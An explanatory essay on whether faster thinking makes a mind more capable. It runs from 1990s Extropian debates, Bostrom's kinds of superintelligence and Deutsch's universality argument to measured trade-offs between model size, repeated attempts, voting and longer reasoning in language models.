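In 1997 members of the Extropians, a mailing list for future technology enthusiasts, debated the same question. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1997) distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He held that speeding up a mind increases only quantitative intelligence, so a dog copied into a computer would still be a dog after millennia. The chess player is a counterexample whenever there is a deadline. Sandberg's claim is more plausible if it concerns the best answer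 a mind would reach with unlimited time.

### Twenty poodles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, had started the discussion by asking whether a human brain, or even a dog's, would become a superintelligence if somebody sped it up enough. His answer relied on Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program that somebody writes on its tape. Bostrom argued roughly as follows:

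1. A Turing machine can compute anything that a brain or a superintelligence does.
2. A patient person with enough scrap paper can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
3. So a person with the right program and enough speed can do anything a superintelligence does.

Bostrom thought that dogs could also run a superintelligent program or simulate a human genius. Trainers would teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, then copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer. The lights would show each dog the next symbol, and the dogs would carry out simple instructions written on the tape. They wouldn't all get bored at once, so the system would use the majority's response and give any dog that disagreed a virtual electric shock.

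The programmer Hal Finney (1997) objected that the plan assumes somebody already has a superintelligent program, which would run much better on an ordinary computer. He also said the intelligence would belong to the program, not to the people or dogs carrying it out. Yudkowsky (1997) agreed that it makes no difference who performs the operations. The same reply is common in discussions of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

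Bostrom (1997) accepted that only the whole system would be superintelligent. Finney had also asked whether a person who thought a million times faster would be a superintelligence using only their own reasoning. Bostrom answered yes, if the person was motivated enough and had learned a "universal intelligence algorithm". He thought such an algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and a clever person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon. He suggested that nobody had bothered to find one because it would be far too inefficient to use.

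This doesn't really answer Finney, because Bostrom's person succeeds by following a program someone else supplied. Jones, the chess player in Block's example, beats a grandmaster in much the same way, by copying another grandmaster's moves. The method would also be very slow. Suppose that simulating a genius takes 10¹⁶ operations for each second of thought, a common rough estimate for a brain, and that a person can do one operation a second by hand. Even after a millionfold speed-up, the person would need about 317 years to simulate one second of thought.

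### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

Bostrom later described three ways a mind could greatly exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his 2014 book on the subject, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

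Bostrom uses animals to argue that quality is separate from speed. An elephant has about 267 billion neurons and a person about 86 billion, according to Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Elephants are intelligent, but they don't do mathematics, so the amount of computing a brain does can't be all that matters. However, elephants use many of those neurons to run a very large body. Some people also can't recognise simple tunes, although they think normally in other ways. Bostrom infers that particular talents need particular circuits, and that some useful talents may need circuits that no human brain has.

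Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do itself, its direct reach, from what it can do by first building something more capable, its indirect reach. All three kinds of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. People have it too, if we can eventually build any of the three. The direct reaches of the three kinds are harder to rank. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must happen in order, while having many minds helps most with tasks that divide into separate parts. Bostrom suspects that a quality superintelligence would be the most capable, because it could solve problems that the others could not solve in practice.

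*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group of minds. It can do the parts of a divided task one after another, without needing to communicate, and it can also do tasks that can't be divided. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would save much less time. A group may have an advantage if its members know different things and approach problems differently. *Superintelligence 5* replies that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This seems right for approaches the mind can think of, but ten people trained in ten professions may suggest approaches that one of them would never consider.

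### Deutsch's argument that minds differ only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there could be a quality superintelligence whose thoughts people could never understand. We can set out his argument like this:

1. With enough time and memory, a human brain can carry out any computation.
2. Creating an explanation is a kind of computation.
3. So with enough time and memory, a person can create any explanation that any other mind can.
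4. Computers, pencils and paper can make up for a person's lack of speed and memory.
5. So people can understand anything that any mind can understand.

In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch says that the universality of computation follows from the laws of physics. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as we like. In a 2011 book, he cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," to support the point about pencils.

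The claim about computation is hard to dispute. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that many people master formal systems that can express any computation, and that some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules. Anyone who can follow those rules with pencil and paper can, in principle, compute anything a computer can. A brain has finite memory, so it isn't universal by itself, but Deutsch allows for extra memory.

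A mind with this kind of universality can carry out every computation, given suitable help, and still be unable to create explanations. If Bostrom is right, a kennel of poodles is universal in this sense, yet poodles don't explain anything. Deutsch himself says that apes copy useful behaviour from each other without understanding what it is for. A person could run a program that produces a given explanation if somebody supplied it, but might never find that program alone.

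Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that any mind able to create explanations at all can create every possible one. He thinks human minds gained this ability all at once. Something similar happened with written numbers. With ten digits and a rule that a digit's place determines its value, people can write any whole number without inventing more symbols. Deutsch also notes that the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees are relatively few, and concludes that we may be only one idea away from building a machine with general intelligence. But a few genetic changes could also have given us a limited ability to create explanations, with higher levels of that ability still possible.

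*A Theory of Understanding* (2026) gives a precise way to describe such limits. In its model, a mind starts with some concepts and has fixed rules, each of which adds a new concept once the mind has the concepts that rule requires. Suppose two minds start with concepts A and B, and both have a rule that leads from these to C, but only one has a rule that leads from C to D. If the other mind runs a million times faster, it reaches C a million times sooner but never reaches D. Deutsch could reply that people's rules are general enough to reach every concept, but he would have to establish this separately, because the model doesn't settle whether it is true.

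Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that being able to carry out a computation doesn't imply understanding it. Some people probably can't understand linear algebra, he writes, but an immortal one who never got bored could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. That person still wouldn't understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would. Einstein's pencil, by contrast, helped him because he could read what he had written and use it in further thinking.

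A defender of Deutsch could say that the person should study linear algebra instead of simulating someone who knows it. Teachers can divide most explanations into small steps, and a patient enough student might learn them all. But suppose a proof is 60,000 pages long. At an hour a page, a person would need about 30 years of full-time work to read it, while a reader a million times faster would finish in under four minutes. The faster reader could check every step and still not see why the theorem is true. Seeing why would take a shorter account of how the steps fit together, and nobody has shown that careful reading always leads to one.

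Deutsch also says that if an explanation were beyond people in principle, the world would in effect be inexplicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. This doesn't follow, since quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural. Deutsch would answer that the comparison fails because chimpanzees can't explain anything, but he would again be assuming that there is only one threshold to cross.

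Deutsch's critics haven't shown that there are more thresholds to cross. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some concepts may be beyond everyone because they would require an IQ above 250. But IQ scores compare people with one another and don't measure how hard a concept is. On the usual scale, about one person in 10²³ would score 250, so the figure means only that nobody scores that high. Yudkowsky's objection is more modest. He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but doubts that such a young species has already crossed them all. One possible further threshold is the ability to rewrite one's own mind to suit each new problem.

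Even if Deutsch is right, "enough time" could be longer than anyone will ever have. Branwen imagines an ant that might understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. No ant will ever have these, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

### Why doing things in order takes time

Yudkowsky's main argument for the value of speed is that many advances have to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet aeroplane before the engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. He calls the length of such a sequence its "serial causal depth". He thinks the eleventh and twenty-first centuries differ mainly because there was time for a long sequence of discoveries in between. Adding people doesn't shorten such a sequence much, because people working on later steps have to wait for the earlier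 ones.

Brains are poor at long sequences of steps. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about 100 steps in a row, although billions of neurons take part. Yudkowsky calculates that a nonstop conversation lasting 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² remarks. A computer processor from 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ operations, one after another, in a day. A single operation does far less than a remark, but the comparison shows that sequences of steps could run much faster than they do in people.

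*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates that present-day transistors are fast enough for a digital mind to think human thoughts 10,000 times faster than a person, even if imitating one firing of a neuron took 1,000 switching steps in a row. The estimate covers only what transistor speed allows, and doesn't show that anyone could build such a machine or afford to run it.

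The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) finds it "hard to relate speed as such" to any advance in a program's intelligence, because enough parallel hardware can always provide more speed. This is true of his example, searching a large memory, but parallel hardware can't start a step until it has the results that step depends on.

Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to argue that many minds are a poor substitute for a better one. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against the rest of the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and young chess stars coordinated them. They played much better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because most voters were far below Kasparov's standard and, as Yudkowsky later added, Kasparov had been reading their discussions.

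Although Yudkowsky values speed, he doubts that faster hardware will be the main way that AI systems improve. He expects better algorithms to matter more, partly because processors' speed on one operation after another had barely improved since 2004. A better algorithm can also save time, by reaching the same conclusion in fewer steps. (The benefit of any extra speed also depends on how long a fast thinker has to wait for experiments and other people.)

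### What a millionfold speed-up buys

We can calculate exactly what speed is worth to a solver with no judgment at all. Suppose that we have a verifier for a problem and want a program that produces the answer, but we have no idea what the program looks like. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, tries every possible program. As Marcus Hutter explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, it runs them all side by side and gives a program that is l bits long a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. A program one bit longer therefore gets half as much time. If a program of length l finds the answer and checks it in t steps, the whole search takes at most

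2ˡ × t steps.

An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, but *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes how to get the same effect by working in rounds. Each round allows more time than the last and includes slightly longer programs, so every program eventually runs.

A search that runs s times faster can complete s times as many steps before a deadline. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of steps needed, so the faster search can find programs that are log₂ s bits longer. A millionfold speed-up therefore adds about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text, and a 10,000-fold speed-up adds about 13 bits. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a measure of difficulty based on the same relationship. It adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, so one more bit counts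 the same as twice as much time.

Suppose the shortest suitable program is 100 bits long and takes one step to run and check. At a billion steps a second, Levin search could take 40 trillion years. With a millionfold speed-up, it could still take 40 million years. But a solver who already knew 80 of the 100 bits would have only 20 left to find, and could finish in about a thousandth of a second at the original speed. One way to understand a better mind is that it already knows something about what the answer looks like.

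People don't solve problems by Levin search in practice, so these figures describe an extreme case. Speed helps much more when the solver has a method and the work grows slowly with the size of the problem.

| Task | How the work grows | What a millionfold speed-up buys |
|---|---|---|
| Reading n pages | n | 1,000,000 times as many pages |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand | n² | Numbers with 1,000 times as many digits |
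| Looking n turns ahead in chess | 35ⁿ | 3.9 more turns |
| Blind search for a program of n bits | 2ⁿ | 20 more bits |

The chess figure is based on about 35 legal moves per turn, with each side's move counted as one turn. A computer that examines every possibility must examine about 35ⁿ positions to look n turns ahead. If it can examine a billion (10⁹) positions, it can look 9 / log₁₀ 35, or about 5.8, turns ahead.

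Now suppose the computer judges moves well enough to consider only six of the 35 each time. With the same billion positions, it can look 9 / log₁₀ 6, or about 11.6, turns ahead. Without the better judgment, it would have to run about 700 million times faster to look that far. The figure of six comes from alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves that can't affect the result. If it always tries the best move first, it has to examine only about √35, or 5.9, moves per turn. If it tries the moves in the worst order, it saves nothing, so its benefit depends on how well the program guesses which moves are good.

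Judgment can also go wrong. If the computer discards the best move 1% of the time, it has about an 11% chance of doing so at least once in 11.6 turns. But a player with good judgment gains more from speed. A millionfold speed-up lets the player who considers six moves look another 7.7 turns ahead, compared with 3.9 for the player who considers all 35.

Kasparov's matches against IBM's Deep Blue show that good judgment can make up for much slower thinking. Yudkowsky estimates that Kasparov considered two moves a second and Deep Blue two billion, although Deep Blue's rate is usually given as about 200 million positions a second. Even at the lower figure, the machine was about 100 million times faster, yet Kasparov beat it in 1996 and lost only narrowly in 1997. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, played far better than Kasparov at 2.8 billion basic operations a second, a speed an ordinary computer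 can reach. Deep Blue's speed had roughly made up for its poorer judgment, but programmers later produced stronger play by improving the judgment.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that progress sped up enormously over 100,000 years while brains ran at the same speed. People must therefore have gained a great deal from something else, such as better methods and larger numbers, but this doesn't show that faster brains would have added little. Finney (1998), answering Hanson in a discussion of Vinge's ideas, suggested that if computers had methods as good as ours and billions of times humanity's computing power, their ability to solve problems might increase by a similar factor. This is plausible if it means solving billions of times as many problems of the kind we solve now. But if harder problems require exponentially more searching, the same computers could solve problems only somewhat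 harder than ours.

### Evolution as a slow, blind search

Evolution has no insight, but it produced the human brain, which is a reason to expect more from blind search than these figures suggest. Damien Sullivan, who posted to the Extropians list as The Low Golden Willow (1997), offered evolution as an example of Bostrom's envelope-sized algorithm: try many things, see which works best, and repeat. Finney (1997) recalled a claim that the engineer Eric Drexler had calculated how tiny, very fast computers could rerun all of evolution in a reasonable time. At a million times the original speed, four billion years of evolution would take 4,000 years.

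Bostrom (1997) doubted that simulating evolution would reliably produce intelligence. The creatures would need a simulated world to live in, which would require more computing. There may also be roughly 10¹⁸ habitable planets, and we know of intelligent life on only one. We could exist only on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so our existence doesn't tell us how many reruns it would take.

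Evolution is also less blind than Levin search, because it keeps partial successes. If a lock opens only when all 100 of its switches are in the right position, someone who gets no clues may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, 100 flips are enough. A slight improvement in an eye is like a click, because it makes the animal more likely to survive. The figure of 20 bits applies only to problems that give no sign of progress until they are solved, and many problems do give such signs.

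But even if a rerun of evolution succeeded, the fast process would have built a better thinker without becoming one itself. In Bostrom's terms, this is evidence about the indirect reach of a fast process, not its direct reach. Speeding up a single dog that never reproduces wouldn't produce any evolution, because evolution requires reproduction.

### Small leads and large consequences

Branwen has a different objection, which is that a small gain in ability can matter a great deal. His target is the argument that AI systems can't change the world much because many important problems become exponentially harder as they get larger. He accepts that a better solver may manage only slightly larger problems, but says a slight advantage is often enough in a contest. For example, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The standard formula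 gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. (Draws make the real calculation more complicated.) A player who sees 9.7 turns ahead would often beat one who sees only 5.8, so the extra 3.9 turns might be worth far more than they sound. Small advantages can also compound, as they do for an investor who earns slightly higher returns each year and becomes much richer over a lifetime.

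Branwen's reply works well for contests, where a player only has to beat an opponent, but less well for tasks with a fixed standard. If the shortest solution to a problem is 130 bits long, a solver who can only search up to 120 bits won't find it, and doesn't get most of the reward for coming close.

### A fast mind that learns

The calculations so far are for a fast mind that doesn't improve with practice. Vinge made a similar assumption when he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. In 1998 he added that people copied into computers and sped up wouldn't become much greater in themselves, because they would keep their original design.

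The history of science suggests that this is too pessimistic. People today have much the same brains as people in the eleventh century, but they can cure infections and calculate the orbits of planets. A thousand years of human life produced insights that nobody had at the start, which Vinge doubted a thousand years of a dog's life could do. Yudkowsky therefore thinks we should imagine a whole civilisation running at high speed rather than a single fast thinker.

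But a civilisation has advantages that a single mind lacks. New people keep arriving, some with unusual talents and many without their teachers' fixed ideas. The physicist Max Planck said that new theories gain acceptance partly because their opponents die. One person living for a thousand years might get stuck in the habits of the first fifty, and would also forget things, though notes would help. A language model with fixed weights can use notes too, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

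Levin search shows why learning can change the result so much. Suppose the 100-bit program consists of two 50-bit parts, and the solver can check each part separately. Finding both takes at most about 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, that is 26 days instead of 40 trillion years, and a millionfold speed-up cuts the time to just over two seconds. The solver can also reuse the parts it finds in other problems. A fast mind of ordinary ability could therefore match a much better one on any problem it can divide into parts that are short enough to find and easy enough to check.

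The solver still has to recognise a useful step, even when the complete answer is far off. The public models in Vassilevska Williams's test succeeded only with her group's notes on which half-finished idea was worth pursuing. A solver that can't judge this may use its extra speed to explore the wrong ideas.

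## How much extra computation makes up for a weaker model

A model can use extra computation to make more attempts at a question or to work longer on one attempt. Researchers first used board games to measure how far this makes up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same standard.

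Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tested language models on competition mathematics and found a much less consistent trade-off between model size and test-time compute, the computation spent on answering. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra test-time compute could help more than switching to a model 14 times as large. On the hardest problems, extra compute helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice.

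### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, five attempts give it a 97% chance of solving the problem at least once. At 1% per attempt, it needs about 300 attempts to reach 95%, and at one in a million it needs about three million. If the chance is zero, no number of attempts is enough. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, so a model that is one-tenth as likely to succeed needs about ten times as many.

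The formula applies to one problem at a time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying it to a model's average success rate gives too optimistic a result. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another never. Its average is 10%, so the formula predicts 88% success after 20 attempts. But the model will almost certainly solve the first problem and never solve the second, so the true figure is 49%.

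The formula also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if a verifier can pick out that attempt. Without a verifier, 298 different answers to an exam question are of little use, even if one of them is probably right.

A common substitute for a verifier is majority voting, which means keeping the most common answer. This works well if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. But suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. More attempts then make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, whereas eight attempts with a verifier would find the right answer 94% of the time.

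### Adding long lists of numbers

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly success falls as a problem gets longer. It tested five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on the output of its R1 reasoning model. One task was to add up between 2 and 500 whole numbers, each from 0 to 100. The models could write out their working but couldn't run a program.

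The share of correct sums fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. If we ignore a small constant that the researchers included for very long lists, and assume that success is certain on an empty list, the chance of adding n numbers correctly is

e^(−n/ν),

where ν is a length that depends on the model. It was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. We would see this pattern if a model had the same chance of a slip at every number. The smallest model would then make a slip on about 3.7% of the numbers and the largest on about 0.27%.

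From these figures we can estimate how many independent tries the smallest model needs to match one try of the largest.

| Numbers to add | Smallest model is right | Largest model is right | Tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 |
| 200 | 1 time in 2,000 | 58% | 1,700 |
| 500 | 1 time in 170 million | 25% | 49 million |

The largest model does about 47 times as much computation per token as the smallest. But the smallest model's correct answers were longer, roughly 15,000 tokens on medium-length lists compared with 9,000 for the largest. One try of the largest model therefore takes about as much computation as 28 tries of the smallest. By this estimate, using the smallest model takes less computation for lists of 50 numbers, but not for lists of 100.

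The last two rows extend the curve far beyond what anyone has observed. Laber and colleagues tested 100 lists of each length, so they couldn't have measured a success rate of one in 170 million. A slight departure from the curve could greatly change the figure of 49 million. The tries also need a verifier, and the obvious way to check a sum is to add the numbers again, which gives the answer without the model. With a tool for running programs, even the smallest model would probably get nearly all of these sums right.

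Addition is also the task on which model size made the clearest difference. When models had to say whether a string of brackets was properly nested, the best statistical fit gave a ν of 27 for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. Larger models still did better on long strings, but mainly because they were right about half the time, as we'd expect from guessing, while smaller ones often gave no answer.

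### Eight tries at writing a program

The results for small models are far more favourable in programming. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that writes programs. The version with 7 billion weights had eight tries at each task, and the version with 32 billion had one. Software ran the small model's programs on a few visible tests and kept one that passed. The researchers then used hidden tests to decide whether that program was correct.

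| | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, eight tries | 77.8% | 89.4% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| Large model, one try | 77.9% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 56.6% |
| Small model's speed advantage | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 5.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Small model's energy saving | 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 6.7 times | 1.3 times |

Eight tries take less than eight times as long as one because a processor can use the same weights for several tries at once. To produce a token, it has to fetch the weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In a simplified calculation that leaves out other delays in real systems, an Nvidia H100 could run about 295 tries side by side before the arithmetic took longer than fetching the weights. On MBPP+, eight tries took the small model 1.73 times as long as one.

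This saving depends on having idle capacity. A laptop with one user has plenty, but a busy data centre can use that capacity to answer other people's questions. The saving also disappears if the small model needs too many tries. On two Apple laptops, the 7-billion-weight model needed two to four tries to match one try from a 14-billion-weight model, and was faster on every test. A 3-billion-weight model needed 16 tries on LiveCodeBench and was slower.

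Small models did so well here because they could already solve most of the tasks some of the time. On BigCodeBench, the 7-billion-weight model was 8.7 percentage points behind the 32-billion-weight one on a single try. With 50 tries each, the gap in tasks solved at least once was only 1.4 points. The larger model was more reliable, but it could solve few tasks that the smaller one couldn't. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, a gap of 5.7 points remained after 50 tries.

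Extra tries can also make up for compressing a model. Galanti and colleagues reduced each weight in a 27-billion-weight model from 16 bits to about one. The compressed model scored between 2.2 and 8.3 points lower on a single try, but needed only two to four tries to make up the loss.

BigCodeBench also shows why average success rates can mislead. The 7-billion-weight model solved about 48% of the tasks on one try. If it had a 48% chance on every task, it would solve more than 99% of them in eight tries. With eight tries it solved 62.7%, partly because some tasks were nearly impossible for it and partly because faulty programs sometimes passed the visible tests.

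Choosing the right program is harder when the model has to write its own tests. A compressed version of the 7-billion-weight model, with 50 tries, solved 67.9% of BigCodeBench tasks with the supplied tests but only 53.5% with tests it had written. Many of its tests gave the same results for correct and faulty programs. On 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks, none of 500 tries produced a correct program, so better tests couldn't have helped. But 500 failures don't prove that the model can't solve a task, because a model that succeeds on 0.6% of tries would still fail 500 times in a row about 5% of the time.

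Comparing eight tries from the smaller model with one from the larger is useful for someone deciding what to run on a laptop, but it favors the smaller model by giving it more tries. With eight tries each, the 14-billion-weight version beat the 7-billion-weight one on all four benchmarks.

Roberts and colleagues asked how developers should train a model that users will run many times. With a fixed amount of computation for answering, halving the number of weights allows twice as many tries. They found that developers should train much smaller models on much more text than the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight recommends. They tested this only on models with fewer than a billion weights, but their result suggests that a small model needn't be as weak as we'd expect from its size.

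### Voting on olympiad problems

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports experiments on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems from a competition that allowed one processor and five hours. The system tried each problem eight times and chose an answer by weighted vote. With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight tries per problem, it averaged 31.0 over three runs.

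Giving the smaller model 32 tries lowered its score to 26. The time limit stayed the same, so each try was shorter, and the share of correct tries fell from 61% to 52%. Dividing a fixed amount of time into too many tries can therefore lower the score. This result doesn't show how the smaller model would have done with four times as much time.

The two models also differ less in computation per token than in total size. The larger one has about six times as many weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. Its extra ability mostly requires more memory, the opposite of what Galanti and colleagues wanted for their laptops.

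Voting helps less if different tries make the same mistake. If the correlation between errors is ρ, N tries help about as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so with a correlation of 0.3, eight tries help about as much as 2.6 independent ones. Nitarach tried to make the errors more varied by telling some tries to work backwards or to start with small cases. Mixtures of these approaches scored between 38 and 40, which is no clear improvement.

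The paper's explanation is that the errors were already uncorrelated, since every estimate of ρ was negative. But its formula for ρ gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem on which some of the N tries succeed and others fail, which is always −0.143 for eight tries. The estimates therefore can't show whether the errors were correlated, though the failure of the mixed prompts is still evidence that mixing prompts this way doesn't help.

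A verifier might have helped more than voting. The competition's organisers found that 20 tries of gpt-oss-120b included a right answer to about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and 100 tries to about 49. Voting over eight tries scored 39.3. Some of the difference between 45.5 and 39.3 comes from the extra tries, and the rest from problems where the model found the right answer but it lost the vote. The answers are whole numbers, so votes are easy to count, but it is often hard to check whether an answer is right. A formal proof would be easier to check, but the model would have to write it.

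### One long attempt or several separate ones

A model can also use extra computation serially, by continuing from what it has already written. Results conflict on whether this is at least as good as starting again. In principle it should be, because the model can correct its mistakes and build on partial results.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on competition mathematics and programming. In parallel sampling, a model solved each problem several times without seeing its other solutions. In sequential sampling, it tried again after seeing either its last solution or all its earlier ones. Parallel sampling did better with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with several smaller open models.

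The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that voting gave the parallel version an advantage, but it still did better when the serial answers were also chosen by voting. The second was that the growing text made the models less accurate, but putting up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated computer code before each question made no noticeable difference. The third, which fitted best, was that models stick too closely to what they have already written. Their later solutions were more alike than independent ones, and they used far fewer thinking tokens on them. In one example, the seventh and eighth solutions made the same false approximation and gave 147 instead of the correct answer, 735.

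Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made a small model think longer in a single attempt by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Dividing the same token budget among separate attempts and taking a vote gave up to about 20% higher accuracy than one very long attempt.

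Some of that gain probably comes from avoiding the harm caused by "Wait". On the school problems, stopping at 1,100 tokens would have scored 17 points higher than continuing to 16,000. Making a model continue after it has finished is also different from training it to use a long attempt well.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a large benefit from serial computation. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named words one after another and asked the model to keep a running total of their numbers. Without writing out its working, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four additions in one reply. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, could do more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

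The researchers also tested models that answered each turn immediately. These models, including the larger ones, became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes in the conversation, but reasoning models did not. Combining parallel answers from a small model did not match the improvement from using a larger one.

These results may differ because of what the tasks require. A running total can't be right unless the previous total was right, so a model that can do only four additions gains little from a hundred separate attempts. Parisa Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025) showed that on some problems about whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, each attempt already ran until the model stopped, so a second attempt didn't have to supply missing steps and was more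 useful if it took a different approach.

Small gains in reliability also matter more on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues calculate that if each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. The second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. To have an even chance of completing a 693-step task, the 99% model would need about 730 independent attempts and a verifier to recognise a successful one.

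### Why longer thinking rarely improves recall

More computation helps much less when the question asks for a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to search and varied how long the models reasoned. Most models showed no consistent gain in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, but got almost the same number of answers right.

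Several models also gave more false answers when they thought for longer. On SimpleQA, a test of facts such as who won a particular award in a particular year, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b the rise was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details until it was "fairly sure", and wrongly answered 2005.

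A few models became more cautious instead. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers at its higher setting, but 93% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA became refusals. Voting among several attempts had a similar effect on most of the models tested. This is useful when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but the models hadn't recalled any more facts.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what thinking can achieve with arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while thinking, and R its final answer. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that knowing Y tells us about X. The theorem is that, for any given question,

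I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

The proof traces how someone's real birthday could affect the model's answer. The birthday may have affected the model's weights during training. After that, the weights and the text so far determine the probability of everything the model writes, so the birthday can affect that text only through the weights. The final answer depends only on the question, that text and perhaps some random choices. These steps can lose information about the birthday but can't add any, so the answer can't tell us more about it than the weights do. This holds for one long attempt, a thousand short ones or any mixture.

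A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers and the model holds I bits about the right one, the chance of an error is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m.

For a birthday, log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model stores 4 bits about somebody's birthday, it must be wrong at least 41% of the time, however much computation it uses. If it stores none, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. The real rate would be 99.7%, because the model could only guess, so the limit is correct but loose.

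The theorem doesn't restrict reasoning, since a multiplication question already determines its answer. Most questions people ask need both recall and reasoning. On a test that requires combining several facts, GPT-5 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with almost no thinking and 64.9% at its lowest normal thinking setting. Even on SimpleQA, that change raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4%. A little thinking evidently helped it recall facts that it held but couldn't produce immediately, though thinking for longer added little.

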